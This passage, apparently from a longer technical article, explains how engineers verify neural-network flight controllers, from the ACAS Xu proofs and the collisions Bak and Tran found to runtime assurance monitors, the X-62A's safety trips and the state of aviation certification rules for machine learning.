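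The resulting table was too large for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training small networks to reproduce the table's scores. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height (Bak and Tran, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

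Each network has 300 neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: turning left or right at 1.5° or 3° per second, or not turning, which is called "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks, including that they always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that for certain inputs, small disturbances couldn't change the output. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

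### From the network to the aircraft

None of these proofs shows that the aircraft avoids a collision. For example, researchers have checked that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property by commanding a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the aircraft continued almost straight into the intruder. Properties like this are open-loop, because they concern a single calculation by the network. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, which also depends on how the aircraft responds and on the network's later commands.

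To prove a closed-loop property, engineers usually compute reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. The software begins with a range of positions, speeds and angles, and bounds the commands the network could give within that range. It then uses the aircraft's equations of motion to find all the states that could follow one control step later, and repeats both steps from those states. If none of the sets overlaps an unsafe region, then in the model no flight from the starting range can become unsafe during the period analyzed.

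The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the software replaces them with simpler shapes that are slightly too large. The excess can grow at every step. Suppose a drone's offset $x$ from its line is at most a metre to either side, and at each step the network moves the drone halfway back. The new offset is $x + u$, with $u = -0.5x$. A crude tool might record only that $x$ is between −1 and 1 and $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and add the two ranges.

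| Steps | True offset, at most | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 3 cm | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 1 mm | 58 m |

The drone is almost exactly on its line after ten steps, but the crude tool can't rule out an offset of 58 metres. This is because, as in the two-neuron example, the tool treats two numbers as independent when one determines the other. Better tools track much of this relationship, but they usually still overestimate the possible offset.

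### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran avoided this growth by working backwards from collisions. They divided all the states in which two aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other into about 1.3 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the states in which a network would have given the advice that leads to that group, and repeated the calculation from those states. If this led back to the edge of the system's range, about 18.5 kilometres from the intruder, they had found a complete path to a collision.

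Researchers also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. That left a finite number of input combinations, so they could check every one by running the network on it instead of reasoning about its neurons. This works for networks of any size, as long as they have few input variables.

The analysis assumed favorable conditions for ACAS Xu, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. It still found collisions, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

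In one collision, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get away in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. A third collision came seconds after the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. When the advice changed, the measured angle to the intruder had jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a likely cause.

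Random simulation under the same assumptions found far fewer of these problems. It found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters at the same height, mostly between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the height difference was also changing, it found only about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 300 million encounters altogether, it found no collision in which the aircraft using ACAS Xu was flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

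The method proved safety for one range of speeds, with the aircraft using the system flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it leaves out most unmanned aircraft because the range begins above airliners' cruising speed.

These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions aren't evidence about any system in service. But the developers had already tested the same networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and the networks had also been through the Reluplex proofs. Neither the tests nor the proofs had established that the aircraft would avoid a collision under ideal conditions.

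### The limit in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison, tests general-purpose tools on closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems, four of which involve aircraft or spacecraft.

| Problem | States in the model | Network | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor rises to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds, 50 steps | Proved |
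| Aeroplane stays within limits on angle and sideways movement | 12 | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | 2 seconds, 20 steps | Disproved |
| VerticalCAS, which avoids collisions by climbing or descending | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks, each with 5 layers of 20 neurons | 10 seconds, 10 steps | Proved for some descent rates, disproved for others |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds, 40 steps | Unsolved |

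Even the quadrotor proof was difficult. One tool finished in 33 seconds, while another split the starting states into 1,024 groups and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only when the range of starting positions and speeds was a hundred times narrower.

The organisers used the same 12 problems in 2025, and the tools proved and disproved essentially the same ones in both years. The main change was speed, with one proof about a double pendulum, for example, taking 14 minutes instead of 40. No controller in the comparison had more than about a thousand neurons.

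The quadrotor's network has three layers of 64 neurons, the same as the MonoRace network that was used to race a real drone. At that size, other parts of the problem are therefore a greater obstacle than the network itself.

| | Proved quadrotor | MonoRace | PHANG-MAN's flying policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 192 | 192 | 12,288 each |
| Commands per second | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Length of flight | 5 seconds | About 17 seconds | Up to 5 minutes |
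| Commands in a row | 50 | About 8,300 | Up to 15,000 |
| Flown on a real aircraft | No | Yes | No |

Pope and colleagues used PHANG-MAN only in simulation, but it gives an idea of how large a dogfighting policy can be. Frequent commands are hard for verification tools because their overestimate of the reachable set can grow with each command. Sasaki and colleagues observe this when the task is to balance a pole on a cart, which takes 500 commands in 10 seconds. Only one tool solved the problem, and only for a smaller range of starting states.

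These limits apply to general tools on shared problems. Bak and Tran's method followed one encounter for 159 seconds, but it modeled the aircraft as points moving at constant speed, without the quadrotor's twelve states. Engineers have to choose between modeling the aircraft in more detail and covering a longer flight.

Another approach, which has no time limit, is to look for a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If engineers can prove that the policy reduces this number at every step, the aircraft can never leave the region where the proof applies. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem of this kind for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The problem has 275 parameters and uses another small network in place of the quadrotor's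 equations of motion.

Tools can handle much larger networks when they check the network alone. The largest network in the same competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the task is to check whether small changes to an image can alter its label, which doesn't involve flight.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. In an ARCH-COMP problem where a robot has to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole ranges of states instead of single states. *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments* (Davies and Sagoo, 2025) proposes training drone policies in steadily harder scenarios, partly to make their behaviour easier to check.

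### What a successful proof leaves open

The quadrotor proof shows that the drone settles at a height of about one metre. The requirement doesn't limit sideways drift, so a drone could meet it and still hit a wall. The model also leaves out wind, drag and motor delay, and gives the network the drone's exact state. Such a proof would not cover MonoRace's accelerometer or camera-cable faults.

A badly chosen requirement can also make a good network fail. In the VerticalCAS problem, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder that is 25 seconds away. The network fails if the height difference is 100 feet or less at any of the next ten one-second checks. Suppose the aircraft starts at 129 feet and is descending at 25.5 feet per second. Even if it immediately accelerates upwards as hard as the rules allow, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder two seconds later, so no advice from the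 network could meet the requirement.

Proofs are also harder for networks that use camera images, because nobody has a formula for every picture a camera might take. One problem in Kaulen and colleagues' competition involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from such images. To make the problem manageable, its designers attached a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. A proof then covers every image the second network can generate, but a real runway may have puddles or shadows that never appear in those images.

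A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, but aircraft computers round their numbers. This rounding can matter in a long flight, as it did in PHANG-MAN's simulated fights. Bak and Tran note that rounding can even invalidate a verification tool's result.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the main open problems as the limited size of the systems that tools can handle, the limited range of properties engineers can express, and the difficulty of building a correct and useful model of the environment. Faster computers would help mainly with the first, since they wouldn't help an engineer specify what counts as a sensible manoeuvre in a dogfight.

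Scripted autonomy has some of the same problems. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote 23 properties that a rule-based program making high-level decisions on a simulated aircraft should satisfy. They based the properties on the rules of the air and good airmanship, and used expert interviews for 15 of them. They then tested the properties with a model checker, software that explores every possible run of a program. The check could cover only the properties they had listed, and checking a minimum separation of 500 feet required a more detailed model of the surroundings.

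When the checker found that one property was false, Webster and colleagues could trace the error to its source in the program, correct it and run the check again. A neural network has no equivalent line of code to correct, so engineers would have to retrain it and repeat every proof. This is one reason to put the most important limits in a simpler monitor outside the network.

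## Limiting the policy in flight

When engineers can't prove that a policy will always fly safely, they can verify a smaller piece of software that overrides it, an approach called runtime assurance. The policy proposes a command, a monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over if it couldn't. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor doesn't depend on how the policy works. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy, or make it far more complex, without verifying the monitor again.

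### A descent towards the ground

The monitor has to predict a crash early enough for a controller to prevent it. For example, no controller can save an aircraft that is 50 metres above the ground and descending at 100 metres per second.

Suppose the backup levels the wings and pulls up. If the aircraft is descending at speed $v$ and can accelerate upwards at $a$, it needs $v^2/2a$ of height to stop descending. At 100 metres per second and a net 4 g, that is about 128 metres. If the pull takes half a second to begin, the aircraft loses another 50 metres first. With a delay of $d$, the backup can recover from height $z$ only if

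$$z \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,d$$

which here comes to 178 metres. The monitor below checks ten times a second, and the policy keeps commanding the same descent.

| Height now | Height after the command | Margin above 178 m | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 190 m | 12 m | Allows the command |
| 190 m | 180 m | 2 m | Allows the command |
| 180 m | 170 m | −8 m | Switches to the backup |

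The pull-up that starts at 180 metres ends about 2 metres above the ground, so a real system would add a buffer. If the altimeter reads 10 metres too high, the monitor switches at a true height of 170 metres. After the half-second delay the aircraft is at 120 metres, and it hits the ground still descending at about 24 metres per second. A monitor that ignored the delay would do worse, because at 170 metres it would calculate a margin of 42 metres and allow the descent to continue.

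A fixed minimum height can't replace this calculation. At 150 metres per second, the same aircraft needs about 362 metres.

### Simplex and automatic ground collision avoidance

The oldest common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex design, for which Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, cite a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University. It switches completely from one controller to the other:

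$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the backup could still recover afterwards} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer also has to decide when to return control to the policy. If control returns as soon as the policy's command passes the test, a policy that keeps commanding a descent may regain and lose control many times a second. This chatter wears out actuators. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition.

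The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g, which in level flight gives a net upward acceleration of 4 g. It keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that the system saved eight pilots and seven aircraft between its introduction in November 2014 and 2019.

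This is good evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can save real fighters. But in all these cases the monitor supervised a human pilot, and people seldom fly close to the ground by mistake. A learned policy might reach the monitor's limits much more often, and in more unusual attitudes.

ASTM International's standard practice for this kind of design, F3269, describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft function within safe bounds when the function is too complex to verify by the usual methods. Regulators decide separately whether to accept such a monitor.

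### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either leaves a command alone or replaces it. A control barrier function changes it only as much as necessary. Engineers define a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the aircraft is in a safe state $x$ and zero at the limit. The command $u$ must then satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at the limit it can't shrink at all. Of the commands that satisfy this condition, the software picks the one closest to the policy's:

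$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

For example, a policy that commands the roll rate might have a bank limit of 30°. The margin $h$ is then 30° minus the bank angle. With $\gamma$ set to 2 per second, the highest permitted roll rate towards the limit is twice the margin per second.

| Bank angle | Highest permitted roll rate | If the policy asks for 20° per second |
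|---|---|---|
| 10° | 40° per second | 20° per second |
| 25° | 10° per second | 10° per second |
| 30° | 0 | 0 |

On a real aircraft, the ailerons change the roll rate, which then changes the bank angle, so engineers have to apply the condition twice. Raguse and colleagues do this to limit a simulated drone to 30° of bank and pitch, with a margin for errors in the aerodynamic model.

The method also needs a command that satisfies the condition and that the aircraft can actually carry out. In a fast dive close to the ground, there may be none. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state and using the smallest margin along its path as $h$. Their filter, Guardrails, then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

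$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the backup begins to affect the command. If the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40° per second and the backup rolls away at 20°, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives a roll of 10° per second towards it, and a $\lambda$ of 0.9 gives 14° away. Blending the two commands takes less computation than searching for the closest safe command, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

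Guardrails flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Guardrails also began to intervene fairly far from the floor.

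Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. That compromise makes sense for a pilot, but engineers might well prefer to give the backup full control sooner when an unproven neural network is flying.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A's own protection is simpler. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and returns control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip things still seem to be going badly at first, then slowly improve.

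The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the core of this system unchanged. Gray calls the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated all of their test flights low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flight.

That rating was possible because a serious accident required several failures together. Suppose an agent heads into danger once every ten hours, and the trips and the pilot fail to recover the aircraft in one such case out of 10,000. Serious failures then happen once in 100,000 hours. Establishing that rate by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours. Engineers would still need evidence for the one in 10,000, but they can provoke trips instead of waiting for them. The evidence also stays valid when they change the agent, as they did constantly during the dogfight tests.

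*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network has its own runtime assurance, and treats safety trips like the X-62A's as a second layer of protection. To reduce the risk further, the plan requires good visibility, scenarios prepared and simulated before the flight, and a minimum altitude that rules out hitting the ground.

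The low risk rating applies to this whole arrangement, so it wouldn't carry over to the same agent on another aircraft. A safety trip ends with a person taking control, so an uncrewed aircraft would need software that can finish the recovery.

In April 2026, the test pilot school tested enhanced safety rules in a project called Have Holidays. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), the rules are meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The project also put another company's agent on the aircraft. The press release shows that the rules reached flight hardware, but it gives no results.

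The switch that returns a VENOM F-16 to its pilot's control protects against many more kinds of problems than a list of limits does, including unexpected ones, but only if the pilot notices the problem in time.

### Training with the filter on

If a filter will supervise the policy in flight, engineers can also use it during training. The policy then explores only safe states, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that this often lets it learn from fewer trials. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Turning off the filter and its penalty made the results worse. On a simulated quadrotor, the average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and one measure of how far the drone strayed tripled.

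The policy can become too dependent on the filter. If a spacecraft approaches a dock too fast and the filter always brakes in time, the policy can dock safely without learning to brake. To see how often this happens, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested them with the filter on and off. The table shows the share of successful dockings for agents trained with one Simplex filter.

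| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, penalty for each intervention | 89% | 92% |

Agents often came to depend on the filter, though this varied between agents trained in the same way with different random seeds. Penalising agents when the filter intervened made dependence less likely. The agents that did best without a filter had usually trained without one, with a penalty for breaking the limits.

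*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy's dependence on its safety filter doesn't matter if the filter stays on. The paper proves that a policy optimal with the filter performs as well, through that same filter, as the best policy that never breaks the limits. The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that blocks every command that would make failure unavoidable and changes no others.

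In tests with a simulated car, one filter simulated the backup before allowing each command. The car broke no limits in five training runs on each of two tasks, and it scored at least as well as a car trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations. The car has an easy backup because it can stop, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do in flight. An aircraft's filter may also have to switch off when a sensor fails, which is when a policy that depends on the filter would need it.

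Filtering can also make it harder for the policy to learn. In the bank example, at 25° the filter turns requests for 20°, 50° and 100° per second into the same 10° per second. The aircraft flies identically and earns the same reward each time, so training doesn't favor the mildest request. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The critic learns the same value for all the blocked requests, and the policy can keep choosing among them without improving.

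The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. With a penalty of 0.001 times the square of the correction, the three requests lose 0.1, 1.6 and 8.1 points, so training again favours milder commands. In Markgraf's simulations with one learning algorithm, such a penalty clearly improved results on a pendulum and a quadrotor. It slightly worsened them on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, and where the penalty can push the policy away from that route.

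A policy can also work against the filter in flight. When Raguse and colleagues left out the adjustment that hides the filter's changes from their learned controller, the controller's corrections grew until they reached their preset bounds.

### Limits that nobody specified

Runtime assurance protects only against the dangers it was designed to detect. In some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits under test covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. The monitor also depends on accurate sensor data. If it used the same position estimate as MonoRace's policy, an overloaded accelerometer would give both a wrong position.

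Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking the monitor's own inputs, for example by rejecting values outside a reasonable range and watching for components that stop sending signals. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty attitude reading it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is sensible when a pilot is flying, but on an uncrewed aircraft it would leave the policy unsupervised. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it, which means engineers still need to test the policy itself.

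### A backup from every permitted state

Some states have no good backup. Auto GCAS, for instance, doesn't start its manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

Defenders reply that engineers can permit only states from which the backup can recover. Before each command, the software simulates the backup from the state the command would produce. It allows the command only if the simulated backup keeps the aircraft within every limit and brings it to a condition it can maintain indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. If the aircraft starts in a permitted state, the backup can then always recover it, at least in the model.

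The real aircraft may not match the model. If the aircraft in the altitude example achieves a net 3.5 g instead of 4, it needs 146 metres instead of 128 to stop descending, and the pull-up that starts at 180 metres fails. Guardrails used a model that treats the X-62A as a single point and ignores wind. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the filter intervene earlier.

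### Interrupting a good manoeuvre

Intervening early can spoil a manoeuvre that would have ended safely. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

To find an acceptable margin, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The resulting rule allows the system to act up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, that is 150 metres of height, so the pull-up in the example could start as high as 328 metres. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.

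A learned policy can learn where the filter acts, although it has no comfort threshold. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the same filter they will use afterwards, so they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Together with Oh's proof, this is a good answer to the worry that filters make policies perform badly. Neither helps if the limits are too strict, because even the best policy within them may then perform poorly.

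### Other aircraft nearby

Unlike the ground, another aircraft can turn. In the X-62A's mock dogfights, the two jets closed at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Suppose they are heading straight for each other at that speed and only one takes avoiding action. At a net 4 g, that jet needs 2.8 seconds to open a gap of 500 feet, plus half a second of delay. In those 3.3 seconds, the jets close about 1.8 kilometres, almost three times the 2,000 feet that separated them at their closest in the tests.

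That calculation assumes the other jet flies straight. If it turns the same way just as hard, the gap never opens. A monitor that guaranteed safety against every possible move would therefore have to keep the aircraft too far apart to dogfight.

Designers assume that the other aircraft will behave reasonably, or make the two aircraft's systems cooperate. They can also give the backup more choices. Hobbs and colleagues mention an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine manoeuvres, whereas the F-16's Auto GCAS has only a pull-up. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a barrier-function filter on a detailed simulation of the X-62A, flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The filter had to steer the simulated jet clear when it headed towards another aircraft. The version of Guardrails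 that flew on the real X-62A had no manoeuvre for avoiding other aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues list this as future work.

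## Why certification rules do not fit a learned policy

A monitor can make it reasonable to test an unproven policy, but an aircraft that carries passengers also needs a regulator's approval. The regulations don't rule out neural networks. In the US, they require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service. The difficulty is that the accepted methods of showing compliance assume that people wrote the software to meet requirements.

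### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Engineers first work out the worst that could happen if a function failed. For airliners, the severity of that outcome sets a limit on how often the failure may occur. It also sets an assurance level, which determines how much evidence the software needs.

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
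| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, with each outcome |
| Major: possible injuries, or a much heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor: a slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | No requirement |
| No effect on safety | None | E | No requirement |

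The limits are looser for smaller aircraft. For the lightest single-engine aeroplanes, US guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million flight hours and assigns level C. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control.

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor or a pump breaks, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. Testing can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so the assurance level instead sets how carefully the software must be developed. DO-178C, the software standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Meeting all 71 doesn't prove any particular failure rate. Regulators accept the standard because software developed this way has a long record of good service.

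### One autopilot rule, from requirement to test

The scripted drone in the first section banked 1.5° for each degree of heading error. With a 30° limit added, this rule would go through the DO-178C process roughly as follows.

The aircraft's requirements include following a leg of its route without banking more than 30°. Engineers derive from this a software requirement to command a bank of 1.5 times the heading error, up to 30° either way. A programmer implements it with one multiplication and two "if" statements, one for each limit. Reviewers can then trace the number 1.5 in the code to the software requirement, and the software requirement to the aircraft requirement.

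The tests come from the requirements, not from the code.

| Heading error | Expected bank |
|---|---|
| 10° right | 15° right |
| 40° right | 30° right |
| 40° left | 30° left |

Engineers then check which code the tests have run. If they forget the third test, the line that limits left banks never runs, and the coverage report shows the gap. Coverage can also reveal behaviour nobody asked for. Suppose the programmer left in a line from an older project that levels the wings below 12 metres per second. No requirement mentions it, so no test triggers it. The coverage report flags the line, and the engineers either delete it or write a requirement for it.

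Level A is stricter about decisions with several conditions. If the rule applies only when the autopilot is on and the position signal is valid, engineers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

### The same steps with a network weight

Now suppose a network the size of MonoRace's, with 10,180 adjustable numbers, does the same job. Its code is short because it only multiplies, adds and applies the activation. Engineers can write a requirement for that code, trace the code to it and test it, and the FAA regards this work as entirely traditional. But the requirement covers only the network's formula, not headings or banks.

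No requirement calls for a particular weight, such as 0.37, on the connection from the twelfth neuron in one layer to the fortieth in the next. Even the neuron's place in the layer is arbitrary. If an engineer swapped the twelfth and thirteenth neurons and moved their weights with them, the network would give the same commands. Ribeiro, an aerospace engineer at Delft, attributes the difficulty to the weights determining the action only in combination. The FAA concludes that training breaks the links between the levels of requirements, since the designer can't derive the weights from the level above or use that level to justify them.

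Coverage requirements fail because a neural network meets them too easily. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, since every input passes through every neuron. A test with a heading error of 10° would run all the code but provide no evidence about how the policy behaves when the error is 40°.

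A stricter measure could require tests with each ReLU neuron both on and off, but a few inputs might satisfy it. Testing every on-off combination of MonoRace's 192 neurons would take up to $2^{192}$ tests, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Neither measure would flag a specific behaviour, as coverage did for the autopilot rule. If the network has learned to level the wings below 12 metres per second, no separate line of code represents that behaviour, so the coverage report cannot flag it.

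### The reward and simulator as a specification

Engineers can still write a requirement for the whole flight, such as reaching B without banking more than 30°, but they have no lower-level requirement that sets the bank angle for each heading error. Training determines that angle, and the result depends on the reward, the simulator, the range of randomisation, the discount factor and, to some extent, the random seed. Changing the penalty for lost time can therefore alter the bank angle at a 10° heading error, much as changing the 1.5 in a hand-written rule would.

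A simulator bug at Delft made turning too hard. In conventional certification terms, this was an error in the specification, but nobody could have found it by reviewing the written requirements.

Training software also resembles a tool that writes flight code. Under aviation rules, engineers must qualify such a tool if they rely on its output unchecked, but may not have to if they check the output fully. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, applies the same principle to AI-based tools. Both options are hard for a learned policy. Qualifying the training software is hard because every simulator is inaccurate in some way, and checking the output is hard because nobody can yet check a policy's behaviour in full.

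### EASA's roadmap, concept papers and proposed rules

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) is a plan, and its concept papers describe the evidence EASA expects to ask for. Binding requirements will come from rulemaking. All of these classify systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions. At level 2, it can act by itself under human supervision, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

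The second concept paper, of March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. It further develops learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants have to show that:

- their data are accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in service;
- the network meets its targets on separate data and tolerates small changes in its inputs;
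- the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained;
- people can understand its outputs well enough for their purpose.

Applicants also have to put a number on how well the network's performance carries over to new cases. One simple way uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a frozen network fails a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent tests, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true failure rate $p$ satisfies

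$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a policy fails 1% of 10,000 tests, its true failure rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin of 1.2 percentage points to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion tests. Other formulas give tighter bounds when failures are rare, but they also assume that the tests resemble conditions in service.

EASA has limited its first approvals to networks that learned offline from labelled examples (supervised learning) and are not used at level A or B. A reward-trained policy that moves an airliner's control surfaces meets neither condition. A lower-level system must still meet all the requirements of its own level, even if the network is only one component. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

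On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had still not responded in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

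The third concept paper comes much closer to covering learned flight control. EASA released the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Its scope includes reinforcement learning and level 3, but the announcement doesn't list learning in flight among the additions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a June 2026 blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, a precise description of the conditions a system can handle substitutes for traceability. Engineers who can't show which requirement produced a command can instead show that the aircraft was within its declared conditions at the time.

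This is a sensible substitute, but it depends on knowing which conditions matter, and SkyDreamer's training ranges didn't show which limit was dangerous.

According to the same post, the draft also includes an unusual incentive. A system that is shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

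Manufacturers would prefer one standard that both regulators accept, as they have with DO-178C. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee, which began by listing the gaps in existing standards. The committee's new standard is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and nothing above level C. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, so the first won't provide a way to approve a policy that learned by trial and error. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the first issue in June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed a target of 31 December 2026.

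Under the draft, engineers write requirements for the network's performance and its data, train and verify the network, and then show that it performs the same way on the aircraft's computer. The usual software and hardware standards apply to that computer without change.

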